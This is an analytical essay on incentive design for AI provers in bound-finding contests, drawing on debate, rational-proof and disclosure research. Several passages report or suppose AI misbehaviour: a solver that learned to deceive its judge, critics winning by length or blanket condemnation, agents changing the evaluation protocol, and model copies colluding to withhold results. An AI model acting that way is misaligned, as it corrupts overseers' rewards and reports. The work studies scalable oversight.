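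The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592, in work first released in 2022. He was then a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593 in 2025.

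On EinsteinArena, agents first tried to fit 594 spheres. The verifier added up the overlaps between all pairs, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement. For some time, agents made small changes to an arrangement that scored 0.156. On 8 April, an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and several rivals began to refine it.

An agent called KawaiiCorgi replaced the score with a simpler formula that a standard algorithm could minimise quickly. According to Bianchi and colleagues, this lowered the remaining overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and can't distinguish such a small overlap from none, so the organisers had to improve the verifier overnight. They eventually raised its precision to 80 digits.

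An overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ still makes an arrangement invalid. But KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost exactly whole numbers. Rounding them removed the overlaps and gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The organisers then had agents extend the result. The same rounding method worked for up to 600 spheres. All the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres had 496 spheres in common, so an agent kept those and looked for more spheres whose coordinates were not whole numbers. It found 108 that fit, for a total of 604. Anyone can check the result by comparing all 182,106 pairs of spheres.

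The arrangement was ready by 11 April, three days after the breakthrough. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) still gave 604 as the latest result in September. The true maximum may be much higher, since the best upper bound listed in Wikipedia's *Kissing number problem* is 868.

A single construction proves a bound on the kissing number, as it does for C₁, so the equivalent task in a causal contest is to search for witness models.

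The episode also shows that a leaderboard can fail to reward a submission that makes later progress possible. The later improvements all depended on the new arrangement of 8 April, but it was invalid, and each agent that reduced the overlap slightly could take first place from its author. If the organisers had instead paid in proportion to the reduction in overlap, the drop from 0.156 to 0.0119 would have earned over 90% of the remaining payment, and the last steps, which made the arrangement valid, would have earned almost nothing. An evaluator could hold back part of the payment until there is a valid result and then divide it among the submissions that led to it.

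Bianchi and colleagues themselves doubt whether a leaderboard gives the right incentives, since it may encourage agents to chase quick gains over slower but more promising ideas. They also point out that the kissing-number result depended on agents sharing information that helped their competitors, although the site rewards them for beating each other.

### Competition or sharing?

EinsteinArena had no comparison group of agents working on the same problems with the same resources but without competing. *Einstein Arena* (2026), AI Engineer's summary of a talk by James Zou, who helped create the site, notes that the talk included no controlled comparison to separate the effect of collaboration from that of more computation. So the 11 records don't show that competition helped, and any benefit could also have come from the shared solutions.

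*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compared teams of agents that could communicate with the same number of independent agents, giving each agent the same model and resources. The communicating teams solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games in ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark. On two games, however, five agents with a fifth of the usual number of moves each did worse than a single agent with the full number. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore do better with one prover than with several.

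*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared three runs in which two agents could see each other's results with three in which they could not. Sharing led to faster progress and a higher average best score. The comparison excludes some programs from the runs without sharing because an audit found that those programs had changed the evaluation protocol.

Isolation may do less harm in a contest for bounds than it did in *AutoScientists* (2026), where six isolated agents tried to improve a program that trains a language model. The agents followed separate paths to incompatible improvements, so their combined progress stalled. Valid intervals from the same assumptions are always compatible, and the evaluator can take their overlap even if the provers never communicate. An evaluator can therefore let provers work separately at first, when seeing a rival's method might narrow their search, and publish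 the certificates later.

To test whether competition itself helps, the evaluator could give two groups of provers the same models, computing time and access to certificates, then pay one group for beating the record and the other a flat fee. If the models respond to payments only when trained to, the evaluator would instead have to train one group on each reward and compare the results.

### Shared blind spots

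A record can stand because the provers have all missed the same argument. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given model can think of sorting pupils into types, however often it tries. Ten copies of that model have at most a 30% chance of finding the school's sharp bound. With ten models whose abilities are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one can think of the sorting argument.

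One warning sign is that all provers stop at the same width with certificates that use the same facts. At the school, they might all submit [0.1, 0.7] and base it on the two pass rates. Ten copies of the same argument provide little more evidence that the bound is sharp than one copy does. The agreement doesn't prove that the bound is loose either, since provers also stop when it is sharp.

The work on C₂ shows how a large group can share a limitation. By April, 17 agents had submitted solutions. The leading agents refined each other's step functions, going from 50,000 steps to 400,000, but reached only 0.9626. The true value is 1.

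Useful variety can come from outside the models. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, Kang describes a team of agents that stopped making progress on C₂ until he suggested maximising A − λB instead of the ratio A/B, where λ is the best ratio found so far. Any solution that makes A − λB positive has a ratio above λ, and the agents used the new formula to find improvements they had missed. These took them to the top of the leaderboard, though their ratio was still far from 1.

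The evaluator should invite models from different developers, give them different certificate formats, and withhold the proof of the current record from some of them. Adding a person with a different approach may help more than a hundred more copies of the same model.

### Tacit agreements to stop

Provers can also stop submitting on purpose. Suppose the record is [0.1, 0.7] and two provers both know the sharp bound, which would earn 30 at the current rate of 100. The evaluator doubles the rate after every month without progress. If both provers wait two months, the payment rises to 120. If each then has an even chance of submitting first, each earns 60 on average, twice what either could earn by submitting today.

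They need not communicate to do this. Each only has to notice that the rate rises and expect the other to wait. Human rivals might not trust each other that far, but copies of one model may expect each other to reason in the same way. More generally, a single prover gains by waiting for another month if

(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1,

where g is the growth of the rate and h is the chance that a rival will submit the bound first. When the rate doubles, g is 1, so waiting pays unless this chance is above 50%.

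Provers on a leaderboard that rewards only rank could also all do half as much work without losing anything, provided their order stayed the same. If their pay depended on the width of their bounds, each would earn less.

Signs of such an agreement include long pauses that end just after the rate rises, and improvements that appear as soon as a newcomer enters. The evaluator can announce a rate that never rises and perhaps falls slowly. It can also run sealed rounds, so that provers can't see whether others are waiting, and regularly admit new provers who have no contact with the old ones. If it still suspects an agreement, it can pay separately for a proof that the accepted bound is loose, which gives an outsider a reason to break the agreement.

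### Trivial records

A contest can produce many records without much progress. Lowering the upper bound on C₁ from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609 improved it by two millionths, while the gap between the known upper and lower bounds is about 0.21. Publishing solutions makes this more likely, because changing the last digits of a rival's solution takes less work than finding a new one.

The evaluator can recognise the problem by plotting the total reduction in width against the number of records. If records keep accumulating while the total hardly changes, and most new certificates differ only slightly from the ones before, the contest is mainly rewarding minor refinements. Paying in proportion to the reduction in width removes most of the incentive to submit them, and a small submission fee can cover the cost of checking. For example, with a rate of 100 per unit of width and a fee of 0.1, a prover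 loses money on any improvement smaller than 0.001.

A fee should not apply to a certificate that uses a new kind of argument, even if its interval is no narrower than the record. At the school, a prover might list the 16 types but use only some of the constraints on their shares, and so get [0.1, 0.7] again. The record would stay the same, but other provers could add the missing constraints and reach [0.4, 0.7].

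## Rewarding a second prover for showing that a bound is loose

Under a record rule, a prover has to find a narrower bound before it can claim that an accepted bound is loose. A challenge lets a prover make that claim before it has a proof, and lets the prover that submitted the bound, here called the defender, reply.

### A challenge, step by step

1. The defender submits an interval with a certificate for each end, and the evaluator checks that it is valid.
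2. The challenger names one end and a margin, for example that the lower end can rise by at least 0.05. The evaluator sets a deadline.
3. The challenger wins by certifying an end that is tighter by at least the margin.
4. The defender wins by submitting a witness model whose effect lies in the part of the interval that the challenger wants to remove.

Suppose the defender submits the school's natural bounds, [0.1, 0.7], and the challenger claims that the lower end can rise by at least 0.2. The challenger wins by submitting the table of weights that certifies a lower end of 0.4. The defender would need a population with an effect below 0.3 to win, but every population that fits the data and the assumptions has an effect of at least 0.4.

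Now suppose the defender submits [0.4, 0.7] and the challenger claims that the lower end can rise by at least 0.05. The defender replies with the population in which all the undetermined pupils would pass without the course. The course's effect in that population is 0.4, so no valid lower end can reach 0.45, and the defender wins.

The two sides cannot both win, because a valid lower end cannot exceed the effect of any witness. One side is always right, because either every compatible population has an effect of at least 0.45, and the lower end can be raised to 0.45, or some compatible population has a smaller effect, and it can't.

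The margin determines how extreme the defender's witness has to be. A witness with an effect of 0.5 defeats the claim that a bound of 0.4 can rise by 0.15, but not the claim that it can rise by 0.05. Challengers will therefore prefer small margins, so the evaluator should set a minimum margin that matches the precision it needs.

A challenger who already has a certificate can submit it as a new record. Challenges are useful when the claim comes before the proof, because the defender learns where to look for a witness and other provers learn where someone suspects that the bound is loose.

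### When neither side delivers

Suppose neither prover has thought of sorting the pupils into types. In one contest, the accepted bound is [0.1, 0.7], and its lower end is loose by 0.3. The challenger claims that the lower end can rise by 0.2 but finds no certificate, and the defender finds no population with an effect below 0.3. In another contest, the accepted bound is [0.4, 0.7], which is sharp. The challenger claims a rise of 0.05 but finds no certificate, and the defender's lowest witness has an effect of 0.5, which is too high to refute the claim. In both contests the evaluator sees a claim with neither a proof nor a refuting witness, so it can't tell which bound is loose.

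This is the evaluator's original problem again, and the evaluator needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. In the table, a successful challenge earns 30:

| Default rule | Payment at the deadline | What the rule invites |
|---|---|---|
| The bound stands | None | Challenges to every bound, and defenders who don't search |
| The challenger loses a deposit | The challenger pays 10 | Silence from provers who have a suspicion but no proof |
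| The evaluator pays by estimated odds | The challenger gets 12 if the evaluator puts the chance of looseness at 40% | Attempts to influence the estimate, and less searching |

If the only result of a failed challenge is that the bound stands, the prover who made it is not penalized. A prover may then as well challenge every bound, so a challenge carries no information. The defender can also win without doing anything, unless the evaluator rewards witness models too.

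With a deposit of 10 and a prize of 30, a challenge is worthwhile only for a prover who sees at least a 25% chance of delivering the certificate. The evaluator can therefore infer from an unresolved challenge that some prover thought the chance was at least that high. But a prover with a promising idea and a 10% chance of making it work won't challenge, so the evaluator won't learn of the idea.

Paying for unresolved challenges according to their estimated odds of being right weakens the incentive to resolve them. If an unresolved challenge earns 12, finding the certificate adds only 18. In the earlier example, where an hour of search has a 1% chance of success, the value of that hour falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Challengers would also choose bounds that look loose. An evaluator who judges by width would pay them for disputing the Oregon bounds on emergency visits, which are wide but sharp. The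 evaluator also cannot use unresolved cases to improve its estimates, because nobody learns whether those bounds were loose.

The evaluator cannot learn from any of these rules whether the bound is sharp, so the choice between them should depend on how each affects searching. Letting the bound stand and rewarding witness models separately does the least harm, because defenders then have a reason to search even when nobody challenges them.

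### Paying for a truthful answer

The evaluator could ask a prover directly whether a bound can be tightened, instead of waiting for a challenger, and pay the prover most for a truthful answer. Rational proofs use this idea. Azar and Micali introduced them with the counting problem described earlier.

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, give a particularly simple payment rule for yes-or-no questions. A prover who answers "no" receives 1/2. A prover who answers "yes" must go through a proof, and receives 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. For a bound, the rule looks like this:

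| Answer: can the lower end rise by at least 0.05? | Payment |
|---|---|
| "It can", with a certificate that passes | 1 |
| "It can", with a certificate that fails | 0 |
| "It cannot" | 1/2 |

In both of the following cases, a prover who can find any certificate that exists earns more by telling the truth. Asked about [0.1, 0.7], it earns 1 by saying that the lower end can rise and 1/2 by saying that it can't. Asked about [0.4, 0.7], it earns 1/2 by saying that the lower end can't rise and 0 by saying that it can, because no certificate will pass.

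The theory assumes provers with unlimited computing power. A real prover has some probability p of producing a working certificate, so "it can" earns p on average while "it cannot" earns 1/2, and the prover should say "it can" only if p is above 1/2. Suppose it is 90% sure that the bound is loose but sees only a 20% chance of finding a certificate. "It can" then earns 0.2 and "it cannot" earns 0.5, so the prover gives the answer it believes is false. "It cannot" therefore means that the prover does not expect to find a certificate. Replacing 1/2 with another number changes the threshold, but the answer still depends on how likely the prover is to find a certificate.

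The evaluator can fix this by splitting the answer in two. Answering "It cannot" with a witness model whose effect is below the disputed value earns 1, the same as a working certificate. Answering "I found neither" establishes nothing about the bound and earns a small amount.

### Utility gaps and lazy provers

The *utility gap* of a payment rule is the least a prover can lose, relative to the most it could have earned, by leading the verifier to a wrong answer. Researchers fix the budget when they compare gaps, because doubling every payment also doubles the gap. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the budget is 1 and the gap is at least 1/6. Their verifier may accept a false proof with probability up to 1/3, so a false "yes" earns at most 1/3, which is 1/6 less than the 1/2 for a truthful "no". Checking a certificate for a bound involves no randomness, so the gap in the table above is 1/2.

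A small gap gives a prover little reason to work, and *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* notes that in cloud computing the payment has to cover the cost of the computation. Even a gap of 1/2 may not cover the cost of a search, because a prover can answer "it cannot" without doing any work and earn half the budget. If an hour of search costs 1 and has a 1% chance of success, searching is worthwhile only when 1% of the other half exceeds 1, so the budget has to be above 200. If answering "it cannot" without searching earned nothing, a budget above 100 would be enough.

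The evaluator should give the answer "it cannot" a share s of the budget that is close to zero, even though this lowers the official utility gap. A prover who misses a possible tightening loses 1 − s, and one who falsely claims a tightening loses s. The gap is largest at s = 1/2, where the smaller of these losses is as large as possible. But missing a tightening is the worse error here because it goes unnoticed, whereas a false claim comes with a certificate that fails, so it can't mislead the evaluator.

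### Judges who watch provers compete

In a *refereed game*, two provers with opposite goals try to convince a judge with limited computing time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a version of this game. In their zero-sum version, two AI models state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

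One of their examples is close to a challenge. Alice is asked for the best holiday destination and says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether somewhere better exists but can compare two places, so Bob wins if he names a better one. If both play perfectly, Alice has to open with the best destination. Similarly, an evaluator who can't compute the sharp bound can compare the widths of two certified bounds, so a prover who expects a perfect opponent has to open with the sharp bound.

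Complexity theory describes how far such procedures reach when the judge has only polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The first three results below are from Irving and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report the other three:

| Procedure | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| One prover submits evidence | NP: questions whose "yes" answers have short, checkable evidence |
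| Debate with one statement and one reply | Σ₂P: questions of whether some statement survives every reply |
| Debate with polynomially many statements | PSPACE: questions answerable with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| Refereed game with one round | Exactly PSPACE |
| Refereed game with polynomially many rounds | Exactly EXP: questions answerable in exponential time |
| Rational proof with one prover | Exactly PSPACE |

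With many rounds, a refereed game can decide harder problems than an open debate can, because the judge can question each prover in private.

PSPACE includes the question of whether a written-out list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, and therefore whether some population fits the data and has an effect below 0.3. In theory, a debate could settle every challenge of this kind, including those in which the unknown shares are multiplied together. But the theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, and they can't when neither prover can find a certificate or a witness, because neither knows which side is right.

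Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It does not hold for an unsupported statement that a bound is sharp. Anyone could have said in 1989 that the natural bounds were the narrowest possible under joint independence, but the refutation took until the mid-1990s. The challenge protocol makes this lie harder by requiring a witness model for it.

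Debate is more helpful for checking long certificates. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of s elementary steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE extended with fixed advice for each input length. A person checking a branch-and-bound certificate with a million pieces could therefore look at just one, provided that Bob can find the faulty piece.

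### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes Bob can't find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice and Bob are given the product of two huge primes, and both can learn from a fast test that it isn't prime. Alice says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks an interval at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor, and lose. In this *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can locate the error. The problem also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

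In their solution, Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each of them is.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns a reward for an error in Bob's probabilities only if she correctly says in which direction he was wrong, so she can't gain from a false claim that she can't find herself. Suppose that one of her ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice chooses is most likely true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she again hides the error among ten smaller claims, he is off by 0.01.

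Honest provers are guaranteed a smaller payoff when their arguments are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the statement that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however the estimator behaves. A dishonest prover can't do much better than zero on average against a suitable estimator. Such an estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not prohibitively more if there are few claims per level. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently,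 which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

Certificates for bounds are about as fragile as arguments can be, because every inequality in them has to hold. Suppose a certificate has about a million pieces and the prover splits it in half 20 times. Both halves must be correct each time, so ρ is 2, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. The estimator can distinguish honest from dishonest provers only if its errors are smaller than that. In the theorem, its workload grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so checking all the pieces would take far less work.

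In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the two roles on questions about long texts. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger models did not learn reliably either. Guan and Hou say these results do not refute the theory, and they blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve. Their experiments can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, that training failed because the models were small, the debates were short, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one.

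The challenge protocol avoids obfuscation more crudely, by accepting only complete certificates and complete witness models. This keeps either prover from winning by hiding an error where the other can't find it, but it also means that hard cases end without a winner.

### What happened in recent debate experiments

Experiments with human judges have been encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate between two AI models, and 60.0% of the time after hearing from a single AI adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.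 Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why such results are mixed. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this judge with one that saw only the solver's output. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. For the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just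 summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Their *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports gains in mathematics.

A program that checks certificates meets the requirement to verify objections automatically. The other requirement still applies in full to bounds. A challenger is useful only if it can find arguments that the defender and the evaluator have missed, so a copy of the defender's model may add little. The finding about further rounds suggests that one claim and one reply are enough.

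Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested training on such debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that set its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that imitated the judge or the critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to also play a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost.

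| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. More importantly, accuracy did not collapse afterwards. This matters for bounds because an evaluator who can't measure looseness wouldn't know when to stop training.

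*Debate with self play best of n optimization* found a similar benefit without training. When a judge chose the best of up to 20 answers to programming questions, having more answers to choose from led to higher ratings but lower accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting better critiques gave no significant further gain. But the test used only ten questions.

Critics can deceive judges too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solver's accuracy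 still improved.

Imitating the judge or writing at length does not affect a program that adds up weights, so these problems largely disappear when the evaluator accepts only certificates and witnesses. They return if a person or a language model has to estimate the odds that an unresolved challenge is right, which is another reason to avoid that default rule. Kenton and colleagues also found in preliminary runs that debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. An unresolved challenge is a draw, so training on challenges may work poorly if most go unresolved.

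All these experiments tested only whether an answer was correct, whereas a challenge to a bound concerns whether a better correct answer exists.

### Deposits that don't silence good challengers

The critic that condemned everything faced no extra penalty for a false objection, so it had no incentive to hold back. The same research update suggests a large penalty whenever the solver can show that an objection is spurious. For bounds, a witness model provides that proof. If nobody finds a witness, the challenger may have been right, and taking its deposit could punish it for a correct objection.

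The evaluator should therefore keep the deposit only if the defender produces a witness. Let R be the prize, D the deposit, p the chance that the challenger finds a certificate and v the chance that the defender finds a witness. Leaving aside the cost of searching, a challenge is worthwhile if

pR > vD.

Suppose the prover with a 10% chance of proving its idea faces a prize of 30, a deposit of 10, and a defender with a 20% chance of finding a witness. The prover expects to gain 3 from the prize and lose 2 from the deposit, so it files the challenge. If it lost the deposit after every failure, it would expect to lose 9 and would not file. Among ten provers with independent ideas of this quality, there is a 65% chance that at least one would succeed, so if none of them filed, the evaluator could miss a much tighter bound.

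This rule has a weakness when witnesses are hard to find, because v is then close to zero and provers lose almost nothing by making baseless challenges. Limiting the number of open challenges per prover helps, as does charging a small fee to cover the evaluator's time.

The deposit should also grow with the margin. If each percentage point of width earns 1, a challenge for 5 points has a prize of 5. With a fixed deposit of 10, lost after any failure, the challenger would need a 67% chance of success to break even. If the deposit is instead one fifth of the prize, the required chance is one in six for every margin.

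### Provers who challenge themselves

An operator can also profit by challenging its own bound from a second account. Suppose it knows the sharp bound for the school but submits [0.1, 0.7] from one account and challenges that bound from the other. If the evaluator pays only for the width removed, the operator earns 30, the same as for submitting [0.4, 0.7] from the start. But if each successful challenge also earns a fixed prize of 50, the operator receives 80.

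Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that provers cooperate to maximise their total payment, however they divide it. *Rational Proofs with Non-Cooperative Provers* points out that real service providers' interests may be neither fully shared nor completely opposed. The evaluator can't tell from the account names how closely the provers' interests align, so it should consider what any group of accounts could earn together.

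Any prize beyond the payment for width has to come from the defender, so that operators gain nothing by challenging their own bounds. For example, if the defender earned 10 for narrowing [0, 0.7] to [0.1, 0.7], the evaluator can hold back 5 for a month and give it to anyone who successfully challenges the new lower end. An operator who controls both accounts only moves 5 from one to the other. An honest defender who didn't know the better argument still keeps 5, so it has a reason to submit a valid bound that may be loose. A larger penalty would make provers keep such bounds to themselves.

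Allied provers can also stage challenges that fail. If the evaluator treats surviving a challenge as a sign that a bound is sharp, an operator can have its second account make ten challenges it never tries to prove. The evaluator should therefore credit the witness models that a challenge produces, not the number of challenges a bound survives. It should also let other provers dispute the same end at any time, so that a staged challenge can't block a real one.

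## Using provers who want different answers

Some provers also care where the interval lies. Suppose a company sells the school its course and enters an AI model that promotes the company's interests. The accepted bound is [0.1, 1], because nobody has yet used the fact that 30% of invited pupils skip the course and pass. The company wants the effect to look large, so its model searches for the argument that raises the lower end from 0.1 to 0.4. The model may also have the argument that lowers the upper end to 0.7. At a rate of 100 per unit of width, submitting that argument earns 30, so the model withholds it if lowering the upper end would cost the company more than 30.

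What the company gains by hiding depends on how the school turns an interval into a decision. Suppose the school pays for the course in proportion to its estimate of the effect:

| Interval submitted | Estimate if the school uses the midpoint | Estimate if it uses the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 1] | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| [0.4, 1] | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.55 | 0.4 |

If the school uses the midpoint, the company gains most from an interval with a loose upper end. If the school uses the lower end, the company still gains by raising it to 0.4, but no longer gains by hiding its model's information about the upper end.

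### Why silence gives the sender away

Economists study such situations as games of verifiable disclosure. A sender knows some fact and can be vague about it or say nothing, but can't lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines each message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one, following *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). A valid bound is similar, since it can be wide but can't leave out the truth.

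Suppose a seller knows whether a machine will last 2, 5 or 8 years and can prove any true statement about it. The buyer considers all three equally likely and pays 100 for each year it expects the machine to last. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect 5 years and pay 500. A seller with an 8-year machine would therefore prove its lifespan and receive 800. The buyer would then expect a silent seller's machine to last 3.5 years, the average of 2 and 5, and pay 350. A seller with a 5-year machine would therefore prove its lifespan too and receive 500. Only sellers with 2-year machines stay silent, and the buyer pays them 200.

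Vague statements don't help the owner either. "At least 5 years" is true of an 8-year machine, but the owner of an 8-year machine would have proved more, so the buyer pays 500. The buyer only has to assume the worst case consistent with the proof.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed it independently in 1981. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for it: the buyer knows that the seller has the information, and disclosure costs nothing.

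The seller must also gain from every improvement in the buyer's opinion, as Lipman (2023) explains in *Hotelling Lectures*. If the price is fixed at 400, a buyer who expects 5 years may buy without any proof. The owner of an 8-year machine then gains nothing by proving its quality, and owners of 2-year machines can sell theirs too. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses how much senders can hide when the receiver has only a limited number of actions. Likewise, if the school only checks whether the lower end reaches 0.3, a model that has proved 0.3 gains nothing by proving 0.4.

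Lipman also describes evidence that works in only one direction. Someone with $20 can prove that they have at least $10 by showing $10, but can't prove that they have no more. People who want to look rich will therefore show all their money, while people who want to look poor will show none, and the observer learns nothing from them. Certificates for the lower end work the same way. A prover who can certify 0.4 can submit a certificate for 0.1 instead, and the evaluator can't tell from it that the prover had a better one. The evaluator should therefore get the lower end from a prover who gains when it rises, and the upper end from one who gains when it falls.

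### When competition is necessary

Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Their answer depends on the person deciding:

| Situation | What Milgrom and Roberts find |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker reasons strategically and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences | Competition may be unnecessary |
| The decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed | Competition is not generally enough |
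| The parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' welfare | Competition can reduce or remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic reasoning |
| Other settings | Only competition and scepticism together are enough |

Opposed interests help a naive buyer, who simply averages the lifetimes that the proofs haven't ruled out. Suppose the machine will last 5 years. Its owner proves that it will last at least 5, so the buyer expects 6.5. A second person who also wants a high price adds nothing, but a competitor who knows the machine and wants a low price will prove that it will last at most 5 years, which leaves only the true value. Whenever the buyer's estimate is wrong, either the owner or the competitor would prefer the truth and can prove it.

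A sceptical evaluator, by contrast, has to know whether a prover wants a high or a low answer to tell which end is unfavourable to the prover. The evaluator may not know this about an AI model.

Much weaker evidence can be enough when the provers are opponents. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, find that surprisingly little has to be provable if the decision-maker knows the speakers' preferences conflict. In Lipman's example, one lawyer wants a judge to award high damages and the other wants low damages. Only the second has evidence, which can rule out just one wrong figure. The first lawyer names a figure. If the second refutes it, the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. The first lawyer therefore names the true amount, which the second can't refute. This works only if the lawyers speak in turn.

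A challenge to a bound has a similar order, but it can end with a false claim unrefuted.

### When evidence may be missing

Unravelling is incomplete if the seller might not have any evidence. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, the sender has complete evidence with some probability and otherwise has none. Suppose half of all machine owners have a test report that shows the lifetime, and the rest know nothing about it. Owners whose report shows 2 years hide it among those without a report. Half of all owners have no report, with an average lifetime of 5 years, and a sixth have a report showing 2 years. The buyer therefore expects

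(1/2 × 5 + 1/6 × 2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 4.25

years after silence. If 90% of owners have reports, silence is worth only 2.75 years, and if all do, it is worth 2. An owner without a report may have an 8-year machine and still receive only 425, or 275 if most others have reports. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the common cause in models of this kind: the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

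Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, works out how a receiver's scepticism should vary with the evidence it expects. Suppose one sender could pass for another by leaving something out. One receiver expects "more evidence" than another if, in every such pair, it considers the first sender relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that the receiver who expects more evidence responds less favourably to every message, whatever its preferences are. Expecting more documents on average isn't enough to guarantee this. As an example, Rappoport cites a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

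The theorem concerns the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) questions the practice of choosing equilibria in the receiver's favor and instead looks for equilibria that survive credible collective deviations.

Costs can also keep senders from disclosing. If a report costs 100, the owner of a 5-year machine still gains by buying it, because proof brings in 500 and silence only 200. But if lifetimes could take any value above 2 years, an owner whose machine was only slightly better than the worst would not pay 100 to prove it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that positive costs need not prevent full disclosure, especially when extreme outcomes are relatively common or the cost varies.

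### Opponents who have different evidence

Milgrom and Roberts' results might suggest that adding an opponent is always safe. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that it isn't. In their model, each sender may have a separate piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question, and wants to push the decision-maker's belief up or down. The effect of a second sender depends on what disclosure and concealment cost:

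- *Neither costs anything.* Each sender discloses exactly what it would disclose alone, so the decision-maker benefits from the additional evidence.
- *Concealment costs more.* Each sender discloses at least as much as it would alone, and the decision-maker benefits twice.
- *Disclosure costs more.* Each sender discloses no more than it would alone, and the decision-maker can end up worse off.

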